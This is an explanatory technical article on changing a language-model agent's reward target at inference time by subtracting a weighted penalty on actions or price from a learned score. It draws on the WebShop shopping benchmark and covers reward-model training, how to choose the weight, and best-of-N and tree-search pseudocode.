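# Steering language-model agents at inference time by changing the reward target

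## What it means to change an agent's reward target at inference time

A language-model agent is a language model that completes tasks by taking a series of actions in an environment, such as searching a website, running code or filling in a form. An agent can finish its task and still behave in ways its user dislikes, for instance by taking unnecessary steps or buying a more expensive product than needed. One remedy is to have the agent generate several courses of action and a second model score each of them. A search then subtracts a penalty from each score and keeps the course of action with the highest total. The reward target is the quantity that the search maximises. Changing it at inference time means changing it while the finished model runs, with no further training.

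Suppose an agent is told to buy a certain running shoe in size 9. In the first attempt, it searches, opens the shoe's page, opens the description, goes back, picks size 8, changes that to size 9 and buys, which takes seven actions. In the second, it searches, opens the page, picks size 9 and buys, which takes four. In the third, it searches, opens the wrong shoe's page and buys immediately, which takes three. Suppose the scoring model gives these attempts 2.1, 2.0 and 0.8. These scores are invented, as is everything in the table.

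| Attempt | Score | Actions | Score minus 0.1 per action | Score minus 2 per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right shoe, long route | 2.1 | 7 | 1.4 | −11.9 |
| Right shoe, short route | 2.0 | 4 | 1.6 | −6.0 |
| Wrong shoe | 0.8 | 3 | 0.5 | −5.2 |

Without a penalty for actions, the long route scores slightly higher than the short one. Subtracting 0.1 per action is enough to rank the short route first. Subtracting 2 per action ranks the wrong shoe first, because saving one click then counts for more than buying what the user wanted.

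*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a shopping agent and gives an example much like the invented one. When the agent chose the most likely action at each step, it wandered for a long time and never found the product. Search guided by the plain score found it by a long route, and search with a penalty on length found it by a short one. This single example was picked for a figure, so it illustrates the idea but isn't evidence of how often it works.

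### Terms and the general formula

An observation is what the environment returns to the agent. In an online shop, this is the text of the current page and perhaps a screenshot. An action is what the agent does, such as typing a query or clicking a button. A trajectory, written h, is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one attempt at a task. A trajectory with N actions contains N + 1 observations because the agent sees a starting page before its first action. A candidate is a trajectory, or part of one, that the search has generated and may choose. The base agent is the agent before any steering.

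"Reward" covers two quantities that can disagree. The task reward is the environment's own measure of how well the agent did the task, and researchers use it for evaluation. The learned score, R(x,h), is a single number that estimates how well the trajectory h fulfils the instruction x. It comes from a reward model, which is separate from the agent. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of trajectories, one matching the instruction and one not. The search has to use the learned score because the task reward is not available when the choice is made. In a benchmark it is available only after the episode ends, and a real shop has no such measure.

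With these terms the general form is short. Given an instruction x and a set H of candidates, choose

h* = the h in H that maximises R(x,h) − λC(h)

Here C(h) is the cost of the trajectory, in whatever unit the user cares about, and λ is the penalty weight, the amount of learned score subtracted per unit of cost. At λ = 0 the search maximises the learned score alone. Chen and colleagues tried two costs in separate runs, with the targets R(x,h) − NumberOfAction(h) and R(x,h) − PriceOfProduct(h). Both targets, as printed, have a weight of one, so each action or dollar subtracts one unit of learned score. The severity of that penalty depends on the scale of R.

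Changing the reward target changes the rule for choosing among candidates. The base agent and the reward model keep their weights (the parameters set in training), and the instruction and the shop stay the same. In the simplest arrangement, best-of-N, the agent generates N candidates independently and the search keeps the one with the highest total, so the new target has no effect until the attempts are complete. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible actions, favouring branches that score well or are little explored, so the target influences which branches grow and therefore what H contains.

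The method can therefore only choose a behaviour that the base agent sometimes produces. If all ten attempts to buy the running shoe take seven actions or more, no value of λ will produce a purchase in four. This follows from the formula and needs no experiment, but it is easy to forget when a penalty seems to have no effect.

The user can change the reward target from one request to the next while keeping the same agent and reward model. Somebody in a hurry can penalize the number of actions, and somebody short of money can penalize high prices. Chen and colleagues contrast this with fine-tuned agents, whose behaviour is "typically fixed during inference". They also point out that many strong models are available only through a provider's interface, where fine-tuning for a particular task is impossible or too expensive. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026)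 describes a similar arrangement for ordinary text generation, in which several reward models, one for each objective, guide a frozen language model and the user sets the weight of each objective. Those reward models act on each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes it, whereas the shopping experiment scored trajectories of clicks.

### Other ways to get the same behaviour

The most obvious alternative is to state the preference in the prompt, but agents often don't follow it. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini received explicit feedback on the cost of its tool calls and still exceeded its budget in 32.8% of tasks. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) likewise found that most models cut back somewhat as the price per call rose, but still systematically overspent. Both results concern spending limits on tool use, which are quite different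 from a mild preference for fewer clicks. They show that agents don't reliably follow prompts, but not how well a penalty would have worked on the same tasks.

Another approach edits the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while running. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, subtracted one fixed vector from the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. This suppressed 36.7% of the tool calls the model would otherwise have made at sampled points in multi-turn tasks. Like changing the reward target, this method leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it needs access to the model's internals and alters the decision directly, without scoring alternatives.

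*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) distinguishes fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights to make desired responses more likely, from test-time steering, which changes only how the model generates its output.

### Two kinds of cost

The length of the trajectory that the search chooses doesn't measure the work it took to find it. Buying the running shoe took four actions, but finding that four-action route took all the attempts, including the failed ones.

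The cost term C(h) in the formula depends only on the chosen trajectory h, not on the search that found it. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 10 trajectories per shopping task and up to 10 actions in each, so a four-action purchase could take as many as 100 actions of exploration, plus the computation needed to run the reward model. Adding a length penalty shortens the final route, but the whole process normally still uses more computation than a single attempt by the base agent.

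Including the search cost in the formula would not help best-of-N either. Once the search has generated ten candidates, their combined cost is the same whichever one it keeps, so subtracting that cost from every total doesn't change the ranking. Search cost does matter when deciding how many candidates to generate.

Which of the two matters more depends on where the agent explores. In a simulator, discarded attempts use only computing time. On a live website, they load real pages, and any attempt that includes the final click on "buy" makes a real purchase. A search that compares ten finished trajectories therefore needs either an environment it can reset or a way to delay the irreversible step until it has chosen a trajectory.

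The literature uses similar notation for both kinds. *ExecTune* (2026) maximises expected task value minus λ times a penalty, as here, but its penalty measures the tokens, waiting time or money used to run the system. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives a tree search a fixed allowance of tool calls and output tokens, shared by all branches, including those that don't lead to the answer.

*RetroAgent* (2026) gives the clearest example of separating search effort from the length of the solution. Its agent plans how to make a molecule by working backwards to available building blocks. The reward has one penalty for the number of calls to a model that proposes single reaction steps, and another for the depth of the route in reaction steps. Each penalty is zero up to 20 calls or steps, then grows by 0.02 for each extra one, up to a maximum of 0.3. A 12-step route that took 32 calls to find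 would lose 0.24 for the search and nothing for its depth. Raising the weight on depth encourages shorter routes, while raising the weight on calls encourages searches that use fewer calls. The penalties are part of the reward used for training, so *RetroAgent* illustrates the distinction but is not an example of steering at inference time.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that looks similar but is different. Its "internal budget" is the computation an agent uses, chiefly tokens, and its "external budget" is the real-world resources the agent's actions commit, such as money, time or warehouse space. The price of a shoe is therefore external. The tokens an agent uses to reason through the four-action purchase are internal, but they belong to the chosen trajectory just as its clicks do.

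### WebShop and its task reward

The main experiment took place in a simulated online shop that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built from about 1.18 million products listed on amazon.com. It comes with 12,087 instructions, which crowd workers wrote after looking at a particular target product. An agent moves between four types of page: a search page, a page of results, a page for each item, and detail pages with an item's description. On the search page it can only type a query, and everywhere else it can only click. Clicking "buy" ends the episode, and the environment then computes a task reward between 0 and 1:

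task reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price point) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

Attributes are properties such as "waterproof", which the shop stores for each product and hides from the agent. Options are the choices a buyer clicks, such as colour or size. The price point is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit in the instruction and 0 otherwise. The type match multiplies everything else and is low when the agent has bought the wrong type of product. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which may share attributes like "non-GMO" and a pack size.

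One of their instructions asks for black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles for rainy weather, for less than $90. This specifies two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and the price, so the denominator is 4. If the type match is 1, a pair that meets every requirement earns 4/4 whether it costs $85 or $45. The same pair at $95 earns 3/4, and so does a $45 pair that is wrong only in colour.

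The task reward already includes price, but only as a yes-or-no test. The instruction always sets the limit above the price of the target product, so at least one suitable purchase passes. Saving another forty dollars below the limit does not raise the reward. A user may well want the agent to buy something cheaper, but the benchmark does not measure this. Exceeding the limit lowers the reward by exactly as much as missing one attribute and does not void the purchase.

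Yao and colleagues report a task score, which is the average task reward times 100 and so includes partial credit, and a success rate, which counts only episodes with a reward of exactly 1. Reinforcement learning raised the task score of their best imitation-trained agent from 59.9 to 62.4 but slightly lowered its success rate, from 29.1% to 28.7%. Chen and colleagues use the measure with partial credit, so a small drop in their figures could mean that a few purchases got much worse or that many got slightly worse.

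The task reward in WebShop does not depend on the number of actions, and shopping well often takes many. A human shopper asked for blackout shades of a given size took 8 actions and earned the full reward, while a trained agent took 3 and earned 0.2. For a hand-painted pillow cover, the human took 17 actions and earned the full reward, while the agent took 3 and earned 0.25. Over the test instructions, human experts averaged 11.3 steps and that agent averaged 4.5. Yao and colleagues also built an oracle with access to the hidden reward, which tries every item in the search results with every option before buying the best. It needs more than a hundred steps per purchase, nearly all of them search cost in the sense above, since anyone who already knew the best item and options could buy it in a few clicks.

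A penalty on price or length can therefore do little to raise task reward. It might help where the learned score failed to exclude a product over the price limit, but otherwise it can at best leave task reward unchanged. Its benefit appears only in a separate measure of actions taken or dollars spent, so a fair test has to include that measure alongside task reward.

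## Defining the new target: learned score, penalty and weight

The target R(x,h) − λC(h) subtracts a penalty C(h), measured in clicks or dollars, from a neural network's score R(x,h). The subtraction makes sense only if the weight λ converts clicks or dollars into score at a rate the user would accept. Choosing that rate requires knowing what a point of score is worth, which depends on how the reward model learned to score.

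### Training a reward model without human labels

Reward models usually learn from people's judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect for trajectories of many steps. Chen and colleagues had a language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, produce the training data instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The language model receives an observation from the environment and a few examples, and writes an instruction that would make sense there.
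2. An agent tries to carry out the instruction, which gives a trajectory.
3. Agents often fail, so the trajectory may not fit the instruction. The language model therefore reads the trajectory and rewrites the instruction to match what the agent did. If the agent set out to buy a green lamp and bought a blue one, the instruction becomes a request for a blue lamp and the trajectory counts as a success.
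4. The language model alters some of the actions, which gives another trajectory that fails the rewritten instruction.

For WebShop, this produced 2,436 pairs of one successful and one failed trajectory, using about 6.6 million tokens. One published pair starts from a request for two Bluetooth speaker units for a soundbar, rated at 4 ohms and 6 watts, for less than $50. In the successful trajectory, the agent buys a 6-watt unit for $28.36. In the failed one, it writes that a product meets the 6-watt requirement, then buys it for $42.66 from a listing that offers only 10, 15 and 20 watts. Both products cost less than $50, so the label depends on the wattage. Because the agent's own reasoning doesn't reliably show which trajectory is right, the reward model has to detect the difference from the product page.

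In Step 3, an agent that wanders through six pages before buying a blue lamp still becomes an example of success. Nothing in this procedure deliberately teaches the reward model to prefer short routes, which is a reason for anyone who wants shorter trajectories to add that preference later as a penalty.

No person checks the labels either. Chen and colleagues give an example from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, where the agent is told to focus on a jug and then move it to a green box in the kitchen. The trajectory labelled as successful stops once the agent focuses on the jug. The example may be abridged, but if it is complete, the reward model was trained on a failure labelled as a success.

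The reward model is VILA, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. VILA normally generates text, so Chen and colleagues added a layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the learned score. The screenshots helped only a little in the shop. With the Llama 70B agent and best-of-N, the average task reward, out of 100, was 62.0 with screenshots and 61.6 without. With a weaker agent, Mistral 7B, it was 54.4 with screenshots and 51.3 without.

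### Pairwise training and the amount of data

The training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(R(x,h⁺) − R(x,h⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h⁺ is the trajectory that fits the instruction x, and h⁻ is the one that doesn't. The loss falls as the score of h⁺ rises above the score of h⁻. A simpler method trains the model to output 1 for every successful trajectory and 0 for every failed one. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on ScienceWorld. They also trained the pairwise version on a fifth and a twenty-fifth of the data, or roughly 810 and 160 pairs. The table gives their best-of-N results on the "seen" task variants, beside each agent's score when it took its most likely action at every step, with no search.

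| Agent | No search | Yes/no training | Pairwise training | Pairwise, 1/5 of data | Pairwise, 1/25 of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 57.2 | 47.2 | 57.3 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B | 29.9 | 27.5 | 35.7 | 31.4 | 29.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.1 | 19.1 | 24.5 | 22.6 | 21.7 |
| Phi 3.8B | 9.5 | 17.7 | 20.0 | 17.9 | 13.9 |

Pairwise training performed better for every agent. With yes/no training, three of the four agents did worse with the search than without it. This is probably because training on ones and zeros doesn't teach a model to score two successes, or two failures, differently, and best-of-N depends on fine distinctions among similar candidates.

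Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller datasets still give a capable reward model. With a reward model trained on about 160 pairs, Phi did score more than four points higher with the search than without it. But with the smaller datasets, Llama 70B scored at least five points higher by taking its own most likely actions than by using the search. Even with all the data, the search raised Llama 70B's score by only a tenth of a point. A stronger agent needs a better reward model before the search is worth running, and a penalty can't fix a score that ranks the wrong candidate first. These comparisons come from science tasks and have no error bars, so they don't establish how many pairs a shopping reward model needs.

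The choice of underlying network mattered about as much. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter VILA with the 13-billion version raised the Llama 70B result from 57.3 to 61.2, while using LLaVA, another 13-billion-parameter vision-language model, lowered it to 44.3.

### Other ways to score a trajectory

Pairwise training is one of several ways to learn the score, and each gives λ a different unit. *AgentRM* (2025) compared three other methods across nine agent tasks, including web navigation, text games and tool use, with five candidates per task.

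| Scoring method | What the score is | Unit of λ | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | a prediction of the value that a tree search assigned to the state | task reward per unit of cost | 61.5 |
| Implicit | a log-likelihood ratio between two language models | log-likelihood per unit of cost | 54.7 |
| Language model as judge | a rating from a prompted model | points on the prompt's scale | 52.1 |
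| No search | none | none | 52.7 |

The explicit method did best and is also the easiest to combine with a penalty. If the score predicts a task reward between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.02 per action subtracts two points out of 100 for each click. However, training needs task rewards from the environment, which the label-free procedure avoids. The result is consistent with the failure of yes/no training on ScienceWorld, because values from a search tree are graded and can rank two partial successes.

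The judge did slightly worse than no search. Chen and colleagues got better results from a judge. With a prompted Llama 70B as its reward model, the Phi agent scored 16.0 on ScienceWorld, compared with 9.5 without search and 20.0 with a trained 3-billion-parameter reward model. Their prompt has the judge give a score from 0 to 1. A penalty of one point per action would be too large for that scale, because a perfect trajectory would score lower than a useless one that was two actions shorter.

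Some newer reward models reason before giving a verdict instead of returning only a number. One is WebArbiter, a 2026 model for web agents listed in the Munich Center for Machine Learning's publications, which improved guided search on a web benchmark by up to 7.2% over the best earlier model of its kind. A penalty can't be subtracted from a verdict without a score, but a user could still choose the candidate with the lowest penalty among those the model approves.

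The preference can also go into the reward model's input. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a model that reads example pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, before it scores anything new. The examples change the scores while the weights stay fixed. On RM-Bench, a test of picking the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. That is about as accurate as an ordinary pairwise reward model, which scored 70.2%, but the new model can also be adjusted through its examples. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, it followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of pairs.

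Hong and colleagues then mixed examples of two conflicting preferences, one for answering requests and one for refusing them. Raising the share of the first kind made the model better at favouring answers where it should and worse at favouring refusals. The share of examples thus acted as a weight, like λ in a penalty. These results are for written answers, and the method is untested on trajectories of clicks. Subtracting a penalty is simpler for a price or a count of actions, because the exact number is already available from the shop or the log. Examples look more useful for preferences that are hard to measure, such as avoiding sellers whose listings seem careless.

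### What one point of learned score is worth

The pairwise loss contains its own unit. It treats σ(R(x,h₁) − R(x,h₂)) as the probability that h₁, and not h₂, is the trajectory that fits the instruction. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Write P for that probability and d for the difference in scores. Then

P = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so the odds are P/(1 − P) = e^d

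A difference of 0 means even odds. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, which makes the probability 73%. A difference of 2 gives odds of 7.4 to 1, and a difference of 3 gives 20 to 1.

With a penalty, h₁ beats h₂ when

R(x,h₁) − R(x,h₂) > λ(C(h₁) − C(h₂))

or, in terms of odds, when e^d is greater than e^(λ × extra cost). So λ is an exchange rate. At λ = 0.2 per action, each extra action has to raise the odds of fitting the instruction by a factor of e^0.2, or about 22%. The inverse is often easier to think about: at that weight, five actions buy one point of score. At 0.05 per dollar, one point costs $20.

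The loss depends only on differences between the scores of trajectories for the same instruction. Adding a constant to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can vary from one instruction to the next, so a score of 2.0 on one shopping task needn't mean the same as 2.0 on another. This fits how Chen and colleagues used the learned score with Reflexion, a method in which the agent retries a task after writing notes on what went wrong. They stopped the retries when the score passed a threshold, which they set separately for different tasks and models.

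The size of the score differences is less well defined than the formula suggests. In every training pair, h⁺ is labelled the winner with certainty, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. If the model can separate all the pairs, the loss has no minimum at any finite gap. The width of the gaps therefore depends on when training stops. For WebShop, Chen and colleagues used the reward model from training step 1,100 for best-of-N and from step 1,200 for tree search, so the same λ could set a slightly different exchange rate between score and penalty in the two searches.

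Hong and colleagues warn of the same tendency in ordinary pairwise models, whose preference probabilities can drift towards 1. Their loss adds a term that pulls each probability back towards even odds. At the setting they chose, the loss for a single example pair is lowest at a probability of 11/12, or a score difference of about 2.4. If a model is trained without such a term, the odds of 148 to 1 implied by a score difference of 5 shouldn't be assumed reliable. It is safer to treat the factor of 2.7 as a measure of the reward model's confidence, and to test separately how often that confidence is justified.

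The odds also refer to the synthetic training pairs. They describe which of two trajectories better fits an instruction that a language model wrote.

### Penalties without a stated weight

When the penalty counts actions, the weight of 1 in the shopping experiment's printed target is strict but plausible. A seven-action purchase has to be about 20 times (e³) as likely to fit the instruction as a four-action one to score equally well, and a reward model can produce gaps of that size.

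The same weight makes little sense for dollars. The two speaker listings differ in price by $14.30. If the right speaker had been the more expensive one, the search would have chosen it only if its learned score were 14.3 points higher, which corresponds to odds of about 1.6 million to one. Training does little to produce such gaps because the loss flattens as the score difference d grows. Its slope with respect to d is −σ(−d), which has a size of 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.007 at a difference of 5 and 0.00005 at a difference of 10. Large scores are still possible because the final layer has no upper limit, but ordinary differences should be a few points. Subtracting raw dollars would then amount to choosing the cheapest candidate and using the learned score to break near-ties.

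The code may scale the price before subtracting it. The paper gives neither a weight nor the range of its scores. Neither the README for the code that Chen and colleagues released nor the download page for the trained reward models, *ARMAP-RM-LoRA* by Heaplax, mentions a penalty weight. The formula as printed implies a weight of 1, but the experiments may have used another, and the WebShop scripts have not been checked for a scaling factor. The price penalty reduced measured task reward by only four to five points out of 100. A hidden scaling factor would explain that, and so would sets of candidates in which even the cheapest product was a fair match.

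### Four candidates under a range of weights

An invented example shows how the chosen purchase changes as λ grows. Suppose the search has produced four candidate purchases for one instruction. The last three columns give the score minus λ times the number of actions.

| Candidate | Score | Actions | Price | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7 | $55 | **1.3** | −0.8 | −3.6 |
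| B | 1.6 | 5 | $48 | 1.1 | **−0.4** | −2.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | $30 | 0.1 | −0.8 | **−2.0** |
| D | 0.9 | 4 | $40 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −2.3 |

Two candidates tie when λ equals the difference in their scores divided by the difference in their costs. A scores 0.4 points higher than B but takes two more actions, so they tie at λ = 0.4/2 = 0.2. B scores 1.2 points higher than C but takes two more actions, so they tie at λ = 1.2/2 = 0.6. A ranks first when λ is below 0.2, B when it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and C when it is above 0.6. With the unweighted penalty (λ = 1), C ranks first, although it is the worst match of the four.

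With a penalty on price, the same calculation shows that the selection switches from A to B at a weight of 0.4/7, or about 0.057 per dollar, and from B to C at 1.2/18, or about 0.067. B is a sensible compromise, $7 cheaper than A for a small loss of score, but it is selected only when the weight falls between those two values, a range about 0.01 wide. A user who tried 0.05 and then 0.07 would go straight from the most expensive product to the cheapest and might conclude that there were no candidates in between. The ranges for length and price differ because the gaps between candidates differ, so a weight that works for one penalty can't be used to predict what will work for the other. At a weight of 1 per dollar, C has the highest total, −29.6, and the next-best candidate is 9.5 points lower.

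Penalties also add up when a user applies both. A penalty of 0.1 per action or 0.03 per dollar is too small to displace A on its own. Together they lower A's score by 0.70 and 1.65, to −0.35, and B's by 0.50 and 1.44, to −0.34, so B wins by 0.01. Long trajectories won't always end in expensive purchases, but when they do, two mild penalties can have the same effect as a single severe penalty.

### What a weighted sum cannot reach

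In this example, D doesn't win at any weight on either penalty. Under the length penalty, D beats B only if λ is above 0.7, because it scores 0.7 points lower and takes one fewer action. It beats C only if λ is below 0.5, because it scores 0.5 points higher and takes one more action. Under the price penalty, the weight would have to be both above 0.0875 and below 0.05 per dollar, which is also impossible.

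D is still on the trade-off curve, because no other candidate is at least as good on both score and length. B scores higher but takes more actions, and C takes fewer actions but scores lower. A user who will tolerate at most four actions should choose D. A hard budget of four actions gives the same result, because it removes A and B, and D scores higher than C.

A graph with the number of actions on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis shows why the penalty fails. Points with the same penalised total lie on a straight line with slope λ, and the candidate with the highest total is the last one this line touches as it moves up. Depending on the slope, that candidate is A, B or C. It is never D, because the straight line from C to B passes over four actions at a score of 1.0, and D scores only 0.9. If D had scored 1.1, it would have been above that line, and every weight between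 0.5 and 0.7 would have selected it. In general, maximising a weighted sum can select only candidates that do not lie below a straight line between two others.

This matters if the user cares about each task rather than the average. Over many tasks with the same four candidates, choosing B half the time and C half the time gives an average of four actions and an average score of 1.0, which is better than choosing D every time. A user running thousands of purchases under an average target therefore loses nothing when the penalty skips D. But skipping D can matter for a single purchase made in a hurry, because the user can't average B and C.

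Changing the form of the penalty can also make D the top choice again. Suppose the penalty applies only to actions beyond the fourth. It then covers three of A's actions, one of B's, and none of C's or D's, so D scores highest at any λ above 0.7. RetroAgent's training penalties had this form. But the user has to know where to set the threshold, and someone who knows that could often set a hard limit instead.

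### How a weight relates to a limit

Any candidate that a positive weight selects is also the best candidate under some limit on C. Suppose h* maximises R − λC. A candidate whose C is no larger than that of h* can't have a higher score, because its total would then be higher too. So h* has the best score among candidates whose C is at most C(h*). For example, the length penalty selects B at λ = 0.3, and so does a limit of five actions. The converse is false, because a limit of four actions selects D but no weight does.

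The mathematical link between the two is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that turns a limit into a price for exceeding it. For a limit b, define

g(λ) = the maximum over all candidates of R(h) + λ(b − C(h))

The term λb is the same for every candidate, so the highest-scoring candidate is the same as under the penalty. A candidate within the limit has C(h) no greater than b, so the added term is zero or positive. Therefore, g(λ) is never below the best score attainable within the limit. Minimizing g(λ) over λ gives the tightest such bound.

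With a limit of five actions, the lowest value of g(λ) is 1.6, which it takes at every weight from 0.2 to 0.6. This equals B's score, so the bound is exact and these weights give the same result as the limit. With a limit of four, the lowest value of g(λ) is 1.0, at λ = 0.6, but the best candidate within the limit is D, which scores 0.9. The difference of 0.1, called the duality gap, equals the depth of the dent in which D sits.

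The multiplier also measures how much a looser limit improves the best score. Raising the limit from three actions to five raises the best score from 0.4 to 1.6, or 0.6 per action. Raising it from five to seven raises the score from 1.6 to 2.0, or 0.2 per action. These two rates are the ends of B's window. A user who weighs each action at more than 0.2 points but less than 0.6 should raise the limit from three to five, but not to seven.

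With a fixed weight of 0.3 per action, the search can accept a ten-action route on tasks where the extra steps greatly improve the match, and will choose a short route on tasks where they add little. A fixed limit of five actions rules out the longer route however much it would improve the match. The weight therefore suits a user who wants effort spent where it helps, unless they have a maximum number of actions they can't exceed, in which case the limit is the better choice.

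### Setting the scale and choosing the weight

A sensible unit for the cost makes typical differences between candidates about 1. Counts of actions already differ by roughly that much. For prices, tens of dollars may work, because the switching points for B become 0.57 and 0.67 per ten dollars, which are easier to search for than 0.057 and 0.067 per dollar. Where the instruction states a price limit, as in WebShop, dividing the price by that limit lets the same weight work for both a $20 cable and a $900 sofa. This also changes the preference, because saving a tenth of the limit then counts the same whether it is $2 or $90.

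Rescaling prices within each set of candidates, so that the cheapest gets 0 and the most expensive gets 1, makes the penalty depend on what else the search found. In the example, prices run from $30 to $55, so a difference of $7 is 0.28 of the range. Adding an irrelevant product at $280 shrinks the same difference to 0.028, which makes the penalty between A and B a tenth as strong although neither has changed. Computing the scale once, on a set of held-out tasks, and then keeping it fixed avoids this problem.

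If an attempt that ends without a purchase is assigned a price of $0, a strong enough price penalty makes it score higher than any actual purchase. Excluding such attempts, or assigning them a price above any real candidate's, prevents this.

The learned score needs a similar check. On held-out tasks where the task reward is available, one can group trajectories by learned score and compute the average task reward of each group. Suppose trajectories with scores of 0.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.0 have average task rewards of 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. Replacing each learned score with its average puts λ in units of task reward, which a user can judge directly. This keeps the ranking without a penalty the same but changes the gaps between candidates, so it can also change which ones a penalty can select. D now gives up 0.10 to save one action compared with B, and gains 0.20 for one more action than C.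 Any weight between 0.10 and 0.20 therefore selects D, whereas no weight could before. The fit will be loose for a pairwise reward model, because its scores can shift in level from one instruction to the next.

It also helps to check at this stage whether the learned score already favours short or long trajectories of equal quality. If failed trajectories in the training data were usually longer than successful ones, the reward model may have learned its own length penalty, and λ adds to it.

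The search for a weight can then begin at λ = 0. With best-of-N, the candidates don't depend on λ, so one saved set per task can be used to test every weight. For any two candidates, the difference in score divided by the difference in penalty gives the exact weight at which the preference switches. With tree search, the target affects which branches grow, so each weight needs a new run. A coarse series of positive weights, each two or three times the last, will locate the region where choices change, and a finer series can then cover that region. The record for each weight should show the average task reward and the average penalty before weighting separately, since the penalised total can't be compared across weights.

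The user can then state a tolerance, such as a loss of at most two points of task reward, and take the weight that saves the most within it. Losses this small are hard to measure. If task reward has a standard deviation of 35 points out of 100 across tasks, the average over 200 tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is more than the tolerance. Comparing two weights on the same tasks and candidates reduces this error a good deal, because most choices will be identical and only the changed ones add noise. The best weight's results are also partly due to luck on the tasks used to choose it, so its final figures should come from other tasks.

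A λ chosen in this way is specific to one reward model. A larger network, more training pairs or another hundred training steps can widen or narrow the gaps between scores, and the same λ then gives clicks or dollars more or less weight relative to the score than intended.

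## Applying the target while the agent searches or decodes

How much a penalty changes an agent's behaviour can depend on when the search applies it. Best-of-N applies it last, tree search earlier, and decoding methods earliest, as the agent writes each word. An early penalty can steer the agent away from a long or expensive route before it wastes effort there, but it must rely on estimates of the route's final score and cost.

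### Best-of-N

With a penalised target, best-of-N takes only a few lines:

```
best_total = −infinity
repeat N times:
    h = one complete attempt by the base agent at instruction x
    if h ends without a purchase, skip it
    total = R(x, h) − λ · C(h)
    if total > best_total:
        best = h
        best_total = total
return best
```

The method needs only the text of the finished attempts, so it works with models available only through a provider's API. The attempts don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time.

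The agent's attempts have to differ for there to be a choice between them. A model varies its attempts by picking each word at random according to its probability, but this can make a typical attempt worse. The table gives the average task reward, out of 100, that Chen and colleagues measured in WebShop without any penalty.

| Agent | One random attempt | Most likely actions | Reflexion | Best-of-N | Tree search |
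|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 52.0 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama 8B | 56.4 | 57.7 | 58.3 | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.7 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| Phi 3.8B | 34.7 | 42.4 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

Mistral 7B scored less than half as much on a random attempt as it did when taking its most likely actions. Best-of-N more than recovered the loss, but when most attempts are poor, few of the short or cheap ones will also be good. A simple precaution is to add the agent's most likely attempt to the candidates. If that attempt ends in a purchase, the search can't return one with a lower penalised total. The task reward can still fall, because the total includes a penalty and an imperfect score.

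### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree search lets attempts share their early steps. Each node of the tree is a state, such as a page reached by a certain series of clicks, and each branch is an action. The search repeats four steps. It walks down the known part of the tree (selection), adds actions that the agent proposes (expansion), follows one route to its end (simulation) and updates the values along that route (backpropagation). During selection, it takes the action with the highest

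Q(s,a) + c √(ln N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)))

Q(s,a) is the value stored for action a in state s. N(s) counts visits to the state, and N(s,a) counts how often the search took the action there. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and the exploration constant c sets its size. Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, used this form to search websites. Combined with the penalised target, it gives:

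```
repeat until the allowance of trajectories runs out:
    s = starting page
    cost = 0
    while s is in the tree and the task is unfinished:
        a = action with the highest Q(s,a) + exploration bonus
        cost = cost + cost of a
        s = page that follows a
    add s to the tree, with the actions the agent proposes there
    let the agent continue to the end, adding to cost as it goes
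    total = R(x, whole trajectory) − λ · cost
    for each (s,a) on the route through the tree:
        N(s,a) = N(s,a) + 1
        Q(s,a) = the larger of Q(s,a) and total
return the trajectory with the highest total
```

The last update follows Chen and colleagues, who store the maximum learned score found after taking an action. Storing the average is more usual, as in Putta and colleagues' search and *SYMPHONY* (2026), a planning method that combines several language models. Suppose three trajectories that open the first search result have penalised totals of 1.4, −0.5 and −0.6, and three that open the second have 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The second result has the higher average (0.5 against 0.1), but the first has the higher maximum (1.4 against 0.6). If the user wants one good purchase and the shop always responds in the same way, the maximum is the better guide, because the search can return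 the 1.4 trajectory and discard the other two. The average would penalise the first result because the agent tends to wander after opening it. However, when the search uses the maximum, a single overrated trajectory can keep drawing it back to the same branch.

A length penalty is easy to update as a branch grows, since every action adds one to the length. Price is harder to track, because a trajectory has no purchase price until the agent buys something. If the search scored unfinished trajectories, those furthest from a purchase would look cheapest. The pseudocode avoids this by completing each trajectory before scoring it.

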